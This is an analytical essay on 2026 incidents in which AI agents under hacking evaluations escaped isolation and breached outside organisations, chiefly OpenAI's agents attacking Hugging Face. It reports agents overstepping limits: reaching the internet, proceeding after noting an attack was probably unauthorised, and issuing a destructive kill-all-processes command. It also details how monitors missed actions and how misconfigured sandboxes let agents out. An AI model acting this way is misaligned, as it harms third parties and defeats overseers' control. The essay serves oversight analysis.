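So the company did reopen a claim about a sandbox that summer, while hacking tests with much less protection continued. It may have treated the two differently because a public submission on GitHub clearly wasn't part of the task. The episode had also disproved an assumption behind those tests, that a blocked agent stops. If OpenAI had searched for other work that relied on this assumption, ExploitGym should have been one of the first things it checked, since it combined persistent models, hacking tasks and reduced safeguards.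 OpenAI doesn't say whether anyone made the connection.

The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, welcomed the pause but was worried that it counted as good news. He argued that watching a model in use is a sound way to find the underlying problem, but that a developer who only patches one symptom after another is "sitting on a time bomb". The next escape came two days after the July repair, which supports his argument. OpenAI replies that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so some failures can be found only through limited use with monitoring and a readiness to pause. That is reasonable if the monitoring works and the developer does pause.

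### What a replay cannot show

Before restoring access, OpenAI put the model back in a few situations where it had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of its unwanted actions, and OpenAI rated all the ones they missed as low severity. One of these was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill on its machine. It did no damage because it timed out. If OpenAI based its rating on that outcome, it made a common mistake with precursors, because the monitor had missed a destructive command that was harmless only by luck.

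OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that a replayed model may not repeat the same action, because its behaviour is partly random and the reconstruction is imperfect. So if nothing bad happens in a replay, the safeguard may have worked, or the model may have done something else.

A developer can avoid this problem by running a new monitor over the records of an old incident. OpenAI says that its later monitoring would have caught the activity in July and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But the agents had reached the internet about 76 hours before they first extracted data from a Hugging Face server. The alert could therefore have come as late as two days after the escape, which would still have been early enough to protect Hugging Face if someone had acted on it.

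Recorded agents also can't react to the monitor, as live ones might. OpenAI had adjusted the monitors used in its investigation to recognise the kinds of behaviour investigators had found. If the current monitoring includes those adjustments, the replay tests it on a case it was tuned to catch.

Even a perfect replay of one incident is only one trial. By the formula for failure-free demands, one success shows with 95% confidence that the probability of failure on demand (PFD) is at most 0.95, which is almost no evidence of reliability. Catching ten different incidents out of ten would lower that bound to 0.26. None of these trials would test the human decision about whether to stop, and on 27 June people who received an alert advised against stopping.

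Nearly all the figures about these incidents are OpenAI's own, including the response times in September. The security company CrowdStrike checked key findings about July, but it was working for OpenAI and its lawyers. Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, independently investigated the agents' behaviour. They had six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), and there was so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. (Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI.)

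### Breaches in a contractor's tests

Models from Anthropic and Meta, like OpenAI's, attacked real organisations during tests. Anthropic identified three incidents in which its Claude models reached the internet during hacking tests and gained unauthorised access to outside organisations. In August, Meta disclosed that a model in development had hacked a third party's system after an independent testing company made a configuration error (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks*, 2026). SecurityWeek's Eduard Kovacs reports that the Anthropic and Meta incidents were all tied to tests by one security firm, Irregular, which has begun to publish detailed reports on their causes.

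The July incident was different because OpenAI ran those tests on its own infrastructure, and the agents had to break through working controls. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn't know existed* reports that in some of the other cases, a configuration error had left a route to the internet open while the models' instructions said they were in a simulation. That one error could defeat two protections, because it opened the network and a model that treated its target as simulated had no reason to hold back. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, sometimes wrote that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised and then did it anyway.

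Failures at companies that share a contractor may not be independent. Suppose Anthropic and Meta each had a 1% chance of such a breach in a given year. If the causes were separate, the chance of both having one that year would be one in 10,000. If half of each company's risk came from one faulty template at the contractor, the chance would be about one in 200. The published accounts show that the same contractor was involved each time, but not that it made the same mistake.

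Several breaches involving one contractor, Irregular, are weaker evidence about isolation in general than the same number involving separate contractors would be. They are much stronger evidence for Irregular's other clients, and the first breach was a reason to reopen every claim that relied on the firm's test environments. A developer can reopen those claims only if its safety case names the contractor as a dependency.

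### Whether the work should have stopped sooner

Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, took the July breach as a sign that developers don't know how to control these models reliably. ChinaTechNews quotes him as saying that the agents understood OpenAI did not want them to break out. If he is right, the case for stopping extends beyond the one server, because repairing the network would not make the agents less willing to attack it. After the August announcement, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing or pausing some of their work but neither was stopping.

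OpenAI describes the July incident as the result of a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. It also argues that it learns which safeguards a model needs by testing without safeguards. It is more critical of itself about the early signs, though its wording varies. The technical report says that some of these signs "could have" triggered an earlier response, while the summary published the same day says they "should have".

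It is fairer to say that OpenAI should have stopped the evaluation on 27 June. Stopping that one evaluation would have delayed some measurements. Continuing it led to a break-in at another company and contributed to weeks of interrupted research, which OpenAI says caused great cost and delay. Stopping in June would have prevented the breach only if OpenAI had also removed the package server's internet access, because agents in ordinary training runs had used that route too. But investigating why the agents were online would have led OpenAI to the server.

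In July, Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that other companies were also demanding to know what had gone wrong, and that OpenAI had promised a technical report without giving a date. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked for "radical transparency" and for $100 million worth of computing power to build defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI published the technical report 36 days after it first disclosed its involvement. Until then, other laboratories had little basis for judging whether their own isolation relied on the same premises.

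In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised assessors "employee-like access". In November the company agreed to let four outside organisations (METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire) examine its models and safeguards from within the company. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx, who says that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to staff it has not already approved.

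OpenAI's terms with Apollo are more favourable in some respects. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee said, Apollo can publicly report the refusal. OpenAI says these first assessments will complement its safety cases, but the four claims Apollo will examine concern whether models try to subvert their developers and whether monitoring would reveal it, not whether isolation holds.

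Access to ordinary employees is important when assessing barriers. In late May, only members of one internal team knew that the isolation had failed. An assessor limited to approved interviewees and official documents would probably not have met them.
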